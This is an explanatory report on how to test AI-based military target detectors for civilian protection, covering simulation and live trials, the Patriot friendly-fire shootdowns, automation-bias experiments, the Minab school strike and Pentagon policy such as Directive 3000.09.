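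### Choosing which scenes to test live

The guidebook recommends starting with small parts of a system, such as a target detector and the camera that supplies its data. Testers first run many cheap experiments, mostly in simulation, to find where performance changes. They then spend their money on a few accurate live tests, add more parts of the system and repeat the cycle. Simulation complements live testing but does not replace it.

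The guidebook suggests saving money by leaving out conditions in which testers already know that the system will fail or easily succeed. For the road detector, the evaluator might skip the nearest lorries filmed from the side in good light, where the simulation shows almost no false flags, and concentrate on distant ones in low sun. This makes sense for finding the limits of performance, but it is riskier for civilian protection because the simulation may be the testers' only evidence that a condition is easy. Most of the traffic will pass in such conditions, so a small error there would affect many people. The evaluator should therefore keep some live passes in these conditions.

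The guidebook covers systems that act physically in the world and excludes decision aids that do not. A strict reading excludes a detector that only shows flags to an analyst, although the same methods suit it. The department says it does not claim that the methods are sufficient to guarantee success.

### Combining results from different kinds of test

By now the evaluator has results from recorded images, simulation and live trials, which differ in fidelity, or how closely they represent real use. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating all of them as one body of evidence. Its example, "Adversary Target Detection", resembles the road detector. A drone films people and vehicles, a neural network finds them, a second program follows them from frame to frame, and a third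 plots their paths on a map.

To vary fidelity, the researchers tested detection of people on original video and two artificially blurred versions. For vehicles, they flew one drone with a low-resolution camera and another with higher resolution and better viewing angles. Because the drones differed in both respects, this comparison could not isolate the effect of resolution. The researchers also compared detection in video-game scenes with detection in combat footage.

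Their proposal has five actions. Applied to the road detector, they might look like this:

1. The developer gives the army summaries of its own tests, even if the underlying data stay secret.
2. Everyone records how each test differed from real use, for example in camera, distance and terrain.
3. The evaluator measures how the results of one test relate to those of another, for example by showing the same lorries to two cameras.
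4. The evaluator combines tests that examine the inside of the software with tests that look only at its inputs and outputs.
5. Statisticians develop a way to merge the results into one estimate.

The first action can take little effort and still be informative. In the example, a map of the errors showed that most missed or wrong detections were near the edges of the image. This would matter a great deal for the road detector, because a person walking towards a truck enters the image at its edge, just as the two seconds for an alert begin.

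The fifth action is the least developed. Seif and colleagues point to methods from fields such as materials design and say that they still need adapting to AI. One standard method uses a large simulation to correct a small live trial:

corrected rate = live rate + b × (simulated rate for all passes − simulated rate for the passes also driven live)

Suppose the evaluator simulates 2,000 look-alike passes, and the detector flags 15 percent. The evaluator then picks 40 of these at random to stage on the range. The detector flagged 8 of those 40 in simulation, or 20 percent, so the sample happened to include more difficult lorries than usual. On the range, it flags 7, or 17.5 percent. The factor b reflects how closely the live and simulated results agree lorry by lorry. If b is 0.75, the corrected rate is 17.5 + 0.75 × (15 − 20), or about 14 percent.

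The benefit depends on how closely the live and simulated results agree. If their correlation is 0.8, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 107 live lorries. If it is 0.3, the simulation adds the equivalent of only about four lorries to the original 40. An army needs live trials to estimate this correlation, so it has to run some before it knows how much live testing the simulation can save.

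### What tests of the Patriot missile system left out

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew. Patriot made the same kind of error as a detector that flags a bus as a military truck, although it classifies radar tracks rather than images and the victims were not civilians. Several investigations examined why the errors occurred.

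The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* counts 11 engagements by US units, two of them against friendly aircraft, which means only 82 percent were correct by that count.

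Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Many of those flights never came near a battery, but if shootdowns happened at random at that rate, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only about a 5 percent chance of producing one.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the circumstances that led a Patriot battery to shoot down the Tornado. The Patriot computer identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by very broad criteria that covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado met those criteria as it descended towards its base. The aircraft's identification system, which should have answered a coded radio signal, had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery's main communications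 equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. They had about one minute to decide, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

A staged trial could have combined these circumstances by having a friendly aircraft descend towards an isolated battery without giving an identification signal. One such trial would have been more informative than hundreds of routine flights. This combination is easier to think of after the accident, but each circumstance was foreseeable on its own.

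The operational tests had been much simpler. In 2004 the Pentagon's test office reported in *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System* that testers could test only one battery at a time because they had only one flight simulator of the kind they needed. It suggested testing during joint exercises with many different aircraft, sensors and weapons. In another report, on aerial targets, the Defense Science Board (2005) noted that the only full-sized aeroplane targets available were drone versions of the F-4. More types of target would have added variety to the enemy aircraft represented in the tests, but the tests also needed friendly aircraft.

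Training had a similar gap. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

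Some weaknesses were already known. The board wrote that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars* that studies he worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 supported the view that its automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because it handled ambiguous cases badly. Crews were initially told not to use that mode, but the Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

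After the loss of the Tornado, crews began keeping their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. Hawley describes how radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready and destroyed the F/A-18. A short rehearsal with one simulated false track might have exposed the misunderstanding, but the Army would have had to hold it during the war, between the two shootdowns.

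## Testing the detector together with its operators and target data

The false radar track led to the destruction of the F/A-18 only because an order was badly worded and a launcher was in automatic mode. Likewise, the road detector's false-alarm rate of 1 percent measures only the first step towards an attack. An analyst then accepts or rejects each flag, and both the analyst and the commander rely on files about which vehicles, depots and buildings belong to the enemy. The whole process can therefore have a much lower error rate than the detector, or a higher one.

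### How much a review helps

On the day with 20 military trucks and 980 civilian vehicles, the detector produces 18 correct flags and about 10 false ones. The table shows what happens to these flags when analysts check carefully and when they have to hurry.

| | No review | Careful review | Hasty review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false flags rejected | 0% | 80% | 30% |
| Share of correct flags rejected | 0% | 5% | 5% |
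| Military trucks confirmed a day | 18 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Civilian vehicles confirmed a day | 9.8 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Civilian share of confirmed flags | 35% | 10% | 29% |

With the same detector in all three columns, operators' haste alone nearly triples the civilian share of confirmed flags. Testing only the software could not reveal this increase.

The share of confirmed flags that are civilian vehicles also depends on the traffic. With only 2 military trucks a day on the road, that share would be more than half, even with careful analysts.

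A better detector can make its users less careful. Suppose the developer cuts the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.2 percent, so analysts see about two false flags a day instead of ten. If they come to trust the detector and reject only 30 percent of its false flags instead of 80, the number of civilian vehicles they confirm falls by less than a third, from 2.0 to 1.4 a day, even though the detector raises only a fifth as many false flags.

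### Three ways to judge the same vehicles

To measure these effects, the evaluator compares analysts alone, the detector alone, and analysts using the detector, all on the same vehicles. An analyst who sees a vehicle twice may remember it, so the evaluator divides the vehicles into two similar sets, A and B. Half of the analysts judge set A unaided and set B with the detector's flags, and the other half do the reverse. The evaluator also varies which task comes first, because analysts get tired.

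Comparing analysts' judgements with and without the detector shows how its flags affect them. If 20 percent of analysts mistake a particular green lorry for an army truck unaided, and 50 percent do so when the detector has flagged it, the flag has misled three analysts in ten. Average accuracy across all vehicles can hide this effect. In the Pentagon test where software and analysts did better together than apart, the software could still have made the analysts less accurate on particular vehicles.

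The evaluator should also count military trucks that the detector misses. Analysts who search the whole picture when unaided may look only at flagged vehicles when they have a detector, so their recall can be lower with the detector than without it.

To measure how many false flags the analysts catch, the evaluator plants some among the correct ones. The planted flags should be errors the detector made in earlier tests. If the evaluator drew boxes around random small cars instead, analysts would reject nearly all of them and the measured catch rate would be far too high. The share of false flags should also match the share on the road. With 10 false flags in every 28, analysts have about as much reason for suspicion as they would on the job. If most flags were false, they would be more suspicious than usual.

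If twenty analysts each judge 28 flags, 10 of them wrong, the test produces 200 judgements of false flags. The evaluator should give different analysts different wrongly flagged vehicles, because if all of them see the same ten, those 200 judgements cover only ten vehicles. Analysts may be told that some flags will be wrong, as in real use, but not how many or which.

The time limit also has to be realistic. One analyst who serves ten drones gets about 280 flags in ten hours, or one every two minutes, and flags will arrive faster when traffic is heavy. The evaluator could run the test at two minutes, 30 seconds and 10 seconds per flag to find where the catch rate starts to fall, which would give the army a limit on how many drones one analyst can serve. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress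 in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Measuring the catch rate at the intended pace would quantify that concern.

### When people and software make the same mistake

Multiplying the detector's error rate by the analysts' gives their combined error rate only if the two kinds of error are unrelated, and they rarely are. Suppose the detector flags 1 percent of civilian vehicles and analysts working without it mistake 2 percent of them for army trucks. Multiplying gives 0.02 percent, or one vehicle every five days if 1,000 civilian vehicles pass each day. The actual rate is likely to be higher because the detector and the analysts can misidentify the same vehicles, such as a green lorry with a canvas cover.

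On the road, 50 of the 980 civilian vehicles are look-alikes, and they account for 7.5 of the day's 9.8 false flags. Suppose analysts working alone mistake 30 percent of look-alikes and 0.5 percent of other vehicles, which is again 2 percent overall.

| How the errors are related | Civilian vehicles confirmed a day | Civilian share of confirmed flags |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.2 | 1% |
| Both do worse on look-alikes, but on different ones | 2.3 | 12% |
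| The analysts mistake every look-alike that the detector flags | 7.5 | 30% |

In the last row, the review does almost nothing for drivers of civilian vehicles that look military, who most need it. The analysts would still catch nearly every false flag on a small car, so the evaluator has to report the catch rate for look-alikes separately. Adding a second analyst would help little, because the same picture could mislead both. An analyst who can send the drone round for another angle, or ask whether anyone has picked up military radio traffic from the lorry, is more likely to catch the error because the new evidence may not be misleading in the same way.

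### Experiments on over-reliance

Automation bias is the habit of following automated advice too readily. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues studied it in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), using a task close to the road analyst's. University students looked at slides of Fort Sill, a US Army post, and used an automated aid to decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first they considered the aid reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. With an explanation they relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

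An army might warn its analysts that the detector confuses canvas-covered lorries with army trucks, to make them more careful. The warning could instead make them less careful about the detector's other errors, by reassuring them that they understand how it fails. The evaluator can test this by warning only half of the analysts and comparing the two groups.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which more than 500 participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a quick series of pictures, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave an opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random, and participants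 could reverse their decision. They usually did so when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

The participants acted reasonably, since they were unsure of their own memories and could not check the robot's. An analyst who can zoom in on a lorry has more evidence. The participants also gave their own answers before hearing the advice, whereas the road analyst sees the flag first and may never form an independent opinion. A test should therefore present flags at the same point in the analyst's work as in real use.

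Experience with AI seems to affect how much people rely on its advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance was highest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew a lot. The study compared different people, so it does not prove that a short course would move an analyst from the first group into the second, but it is a good reason to test analysts after their training on the detector rather than before.

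None of these participants were professional analysts, who might do better because they know the work or worse because they work twelve-hour shifts. The experiments show that over-reliance is common enough to test for, but the army has to measure how often its own operators catch the detector's errors.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had its own website. According to Military Times, it stood fewer than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016.

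Investigators soon suspected the target data. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The inquiry found that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had flagged the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

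NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But the article also describes a commercial satellite image from 2018 with painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Seven-year-old imagery would date from 2019 and ought to have shown these features too, so either the officials' imagery was older than reported or nobody recognised what it showed.

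#### The dispute over AI's part

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former officials, that people had caused the error. The IRGC compound was probably on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and they had missed both the new walls and public information about the school. Albergotti wrote that the software was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets, and that closer computer analysis of the images, or an internet search, could have prevented the strike.

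Bloomberg's sources, more than two dozen current and former officials, described a larger role for AI. According to NDTV's account of the Bloomberg report, the school was in the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes the system, replied that it was not responsible for vouching for the data or finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error.

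CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the platform for developing targets did contain alerts about old intelligence, but that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again.

Most of these accounts are compatible, because some people can enter wrong data and others can then trust software to find the mistake. The accounts disagree most sharply about whether the staff waited in vain for a warning or dismissed one they received. These faults need different fixes, and a log of what the system displayed and who saw it would show which one occurred. However, all the sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published its evidence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school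 strike* rightly cautions that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

Officials told Bloomberg that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. The review was not mandatory, and Central Command's team of such specialists had shrunk from ten people to one. According to The Decoder, a formal check of the intelligence behind a target is also optional, and it is unclear whether anyone ordered one.

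#### The death toll and the inquiry

Published death tolls range from 156 to 175. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in early April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Defense One (2026) put the total at 175 in March. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (Sputnik, 2026) gives 168 dead, including 123 children aged 7 to 12. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its article summarizes an Iranian state broadcast. Bloomberg also counts at least 123 children, so the figures for children differ less than the totals.

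The official inquiry into the Iran school strike began in March. In October, officials said it had been all but complete for several months, while advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions to force the report's release.

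Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day. The finding is not binding. Sputnik reports that Iran has started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

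### Testing the target data

A detector that labelled the school "building", or more precisely "two-storey building beside a naval base", would have been right. But the target database listed the school as an IRGC facility, so an evaluator who scored the result against that database would have recorded a correct identification. Even perfect recognition does not prevent an attack on the wrong target when the database is wrong, and a test that takes its correct answers from the same database will never reveal the error.

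To test the files, the evaluator could pick 200 entries from a target list and use independent sources, such as school registers, recent photographs and people who know the area, to establish what each site is used for now. The sample should include 20 sites that have changed to civilian use. Targeting staff then process all 200 entries with their usual software at the pace planned for a war, and the evaluator counts how many of the 20 they remove and at which step. Even if they remove all 20, the upper bound on their miss rate is 14 percent, so the test is more useful for finding a bad process than for certifying a good one.

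The evaluator should also test what staff believe about their software. At Central Command, some staff apparently expected a check that the supplier says was never its responsibility. Including a few target entries with plainly outdated pictures would show whether the system warns staff and whether they notice the warning and act on it.

Software may well help. After the strike, Palantir reportedly changed its product to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. Suppose such a tool examines 1,000 sites, 20 of which have become civilian, and flags 90 percent of those 20 but also 10 percent of the others. Staff would have to recheck 116 sites. At an hour each, that is about three weeks' work for one person, which is manageable for a list that an army has kept for years. But 2 of the 884 unflagged sites would also be civilian, and staff who trusted the tool might never look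 at them.

Haste is harder to justify when striking a pre-planned target than a moving truck. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as responding to an attack. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, said in The Intercept (2026) that the first imagery and intelligence on a target are "just the start".

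The road detector can run into the same problem. Suppose the army's files list a warehouse as a military depot, but a grain merchant took it over in the spring and bought some old army trucks. The detector flags one of the trucks as it leaves, and the analyst checks the file, which still lists the warehouse as a depot. The truck's shape and the address both match, but the driver is a civilian. An evaluator should plant a few cases like this among the test flags to see whether analysts check how old the file is.

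### Kabul, August 2021

People can make this kind of mistake without a detector. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, US forces used a drone to follow a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing another attack and fired a missile at the car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he had loaded held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

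The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted on 17 September that it was a mistake. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law but blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The intelligence had mentioned a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul, and once the team had picked one out, ordinary errands looked suspicious. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

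Eight hours of watching did not correct the error, so extra time helps only if somebody uses it to look for evidence that the target has been misidentified. Said recommended a separate team to challenge such decisions. An evaluator could test how much an intelligence tip influences analysts by showing the same drone video to two groups, one with the tip and one without. If 80 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second see a bomber, the tip accounts for most of the first group's identifications.

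### Did civilian deaths fall after AI arrived?

Tests on planted flags cannot show whether fewer civilians die in real wars. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which The Intercept published with the monitoring group Airwars, compares the two years before the US military introduced Project Maven's detectors in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts.

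| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The change in the last row is also uncertain, because with so few strikes, a gap of about that size would appear by chance roughly one time in four even if the true risk had stayed the same.

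The timing also doesn't prove that Maven caused the change. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that strikes would not injure or kill noncombatants. The first two-year period therefore includes time under both the strict rules and the looser ones. According to Bot Mutiny, lower-ranking commanders also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and The Intercept's article concedes that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible".

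Even the number of deaths is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, whereas US forces confirm five, which would be too few to compare.

Shabibi also describes one attack in which AI seems to have played a direct part. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the detector correctly identified a vehicle, and in doing so endangered three civilians whom the human observers would have overlooked.

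There is even less evidence that AI reduces civilian harm. A defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, and Palantir makes a similar claim. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the company's software can search the area around a proposed target for schools and hospitals, and commanders choose the radius and the data. This could plausibly save lives, but the magazine's article has no figures comparing casualties with and without the software. Shabibi's statement that there is no evidence of reduced harm is fair, although the Somali figures do not show that AI increased harm either.

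A convincing comparison would need to include strikes made with and without the software, in the same months and under the same rules. An army could introduce the software in a randomly chosen half of its units and publish the results for both halves. If one in seven strikes harms civilians without the software, and the software prevents a third of those cases, the army would need roughly 700 strikes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

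The army would have to compare total harm as well as harm per strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the software helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as was possible before. If software halved the civilian deaths per strike but an army used it to carry out ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians would die.

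## Deciding whether to field the system and when to test it again

An army has to base its decision about the road detector on the benchmark, the look-alike tests, the staged trial and the operator tests, because it can't wait for a comparison of 1,400 strikes. It can reject the detector, field it for its full intended use, or field it within narrower limits.

### From results to a decision

Suppose the developer has improved the detector again. In a sample of ordinary traffic, the new version flags 12 of 1,950 civilian vehicles, the most the test allows. Eight of those 12 are among the 100 look-alikes in the sample. The detector also finds 96 of 100 military trucks, so it meets both the 1 percent limit on false alarms and the 90 percent recall requirement. On the road, it would raise about 25 flags a day, 6 of them false.

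The other results are mixed.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The detector meets both limits in daylight and dry weather | Field it on this road in those conditions |
| It flags 8 percent of look-alikes | Use its flags only as cues, and attack no flagged vehicle without a second source, such as radio traffic |
| The emblem alert worked for all 299 vehicles, but none was more than 1,500 metres away | Keep the drone within 1,500 metres |
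| The alert for people near a truck takes 2.2 seconds instead of 2 | Have a second operator watch the area around the truck until the developer fixes the delay |
| Analysts catch 80 percent of false flags in two minutes each, but 30 percent when they hurry | Give each analyst no more than ten drones |
| Nobody tested the detector at night, in rain or in snow | Do not use it then |
| The army also wants it to release a weapon without review | Reject this use |

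A limit on the detector's use works only if users can tell when they have reached it or the software enforces it. Pilots can check the weather, and the developer can make the software hide flags beyond 1,500 metres. A rule against trusting the detector with types of lorry missing from its training data would be useless, because the analyst doesn't know which types those are. If serious errors occur in all conditions and on ordinary traffic, no limit will prevent them in normal use, and the army should reject the detector.

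A test can be inconclusive. With 15 false flags instead of 12, the measured rate would be 0.8 percent, but the upper bound would be about 1.2 percent, so the test wouldn't show whether the detector meets the limit. If the army keeps the detector out of use until a further test, the developer and the troops who wanted it have to wait, even though it may meet the limit. If the army fields it in the meantime, civilian drivers bear the risk that it doesn't.

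### What the test report must contain

Officials who did not attend the tests can set sensible limits only if the report includes:

- the versions of the detector, camera and onboard computer, and the threshold
- the intended use and the traffic mix that the evaluator assumed
- the number of different vehicles, the errors and the upper bound for each requirement, with separate figures for look-alikes, ambulances and difficult conditions
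- every attempt at each test, and every recording that the evaluator excluded, with the reason
- the share of false flags that analysts caught, and the time they had
- the source and age of the target data
- images of the worst errors
- the conditions that nobody tested
- who ran and paid for the tests, and which test data the developer had seen.

Descriptions of untested conditions need to be specific enough for a pilot to apply, such as "no tests in rain, at night or on vehicles covered in mud" rather than "limited data for adverse environments". If no ambulances were tested in rain, a table that lists "0 errors" for them should also show that the number tested was 0, so that readers don't mistake a lack of tests for a good result.

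### Who decides, and how independent they are

Neither the developer nor the unit waiting for the detector should judge the results alone. An independent evaluator needs access to the raw data, the right to report to someone above the programme, and a budget that doesn't depend on the outcome.

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation comes closest to this. Congress created the post in 1983, and the director reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. Under Directive 3000.09, the director approves operational test plans for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in the largest programmes and in any others that the department puts under the office's oversight. A modest software purchase like the road detector might not fall into either group.

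In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. In his memorandum, he justified the cut by describing some of the office's functions as redundant. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own operational test organisations, which could take over some of the work. If they don't, the office will have to oversee fewer programmes or examine each one less closely.

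Testing may also move closer to the users. Hegseth plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies an existing task force as the body to watch for combined operational testing, training and deployment, and adds that a Senate defense bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders expect the defense secretary to "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no law.

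Testers inside such a command would know how soldiers really use drones, which should make their tests more realistic. But their commander would be responsible both for fielding drones quickly and for announcing that one was not ready.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however they are purchased. The weapon must work against an enemy who adapts and complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't complete the attack within those limits, it must stop or get the operator's input. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

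The 2012 version of the directive required testing and training to "ensure" these results. The 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, calls "a softer requirement" in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The new wording better reflects what testing can show, since no finite test can ensure that a detector will never flag a bus. But it gives no figure for sufficient confidence. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but doesn't set any, so two officials could read the same test report and disagree about whether the confidence was sufficient.

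The directive also requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review and approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it and that a monitoring regime is in place. Three versions of the road drone would fall under different rules.

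| Version of the drone | Testing under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, shows flags to an analyst | Probably not required | No |
| Armed, attacks only trucks that an operator has selected | Required | No |
| Armed, selects and attacks trucks itself | Required | Yes |

The difference between the last two rows depends partly on intention. The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that is "intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected. Two drones could therefore run identical software, and only the one the army intended to use autonomously would need the review.

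Some autonomous weapons are exempt too, including supervised ones that defend bases or vehicles against attacking missiles, aircraft and other equipment. A system like Patriot, which destroyed a friendly aircraft while in automatic mode, would probably be exempt.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Depending on the definition, this could bring the unarmed drone under the testing rules. That makes sense, because a wrong flag is just as dangerous if another aircraft fires the missile. But a very broad definition would also cover ordinary map and database tools and could overwhelm the reviewers.

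In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't cover the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, but senior officials no longer have to verify that anyone has carried them out. AGORA's archive of AI legislation includes a provision on reporting these waivers, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. Outsiders know little about the reviews themselves. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

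"Unintended engagement", one of the directive's central terms, suits the road detector poorly. It means a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. But an analyst who mistakes a green civilian lorry for an army truck and approves an attack on it did intend to hit that lorry. Evaluators who read the definition narrowly could therefore leave out the main way a wrong flag kills civilians.

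### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty does not bind the United States, but Directive 3000.09 requires a similar review whenever the department buys or modifies a weapon that the directive covers. Weapons that need senior approval get a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

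A lawyer who reviews an armed version of the road drone has to decide whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. The lawyer needs the error rates for the traffic the drone will meet, the conditions that raise them, the share of errors that analysts catch, and a description of what the weapon does when the detector's confidence is low. A claim of "99 percent accuracy" wouldn't help. The words "some or all circumstances" allow a partial answer. If the test results are good for daytime and there are none for night, the lawyer could approve the drone for daytime use only.

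Retraining complicates the legal review, because the lawyer approves a weapon on the evidence of one version and the army may use another a month later. The approval should name the version tested and list the changes that would end the approval. Article 36 less clearly covers an unarmed drone that only flags objects for an analyst. An army could review it anyway, and would need the same test results.

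The United Kingdom has ratified the Protocol, so Article 36 binds it. The Ministry of Defence also has an AI policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which directs staff on how to put the ministry's ethical principles for AI into practice. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, established in 2021 to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge". Such a panel could ask why nobody had tested the emblem alert beyond 1,500 metres. But an advisory panel can't stop a system from entering service, and its questions are limited by the quality of the test reports it sees.

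### US policy under revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Searches in December found no updated directive. The department may have issued one without publishing it, as NDTV reports it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

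The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also orders "rigorous" testing. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and refers to a future test range for national security uses. Its effect on civilian protection will depend on which tests the department considers unnecessary.

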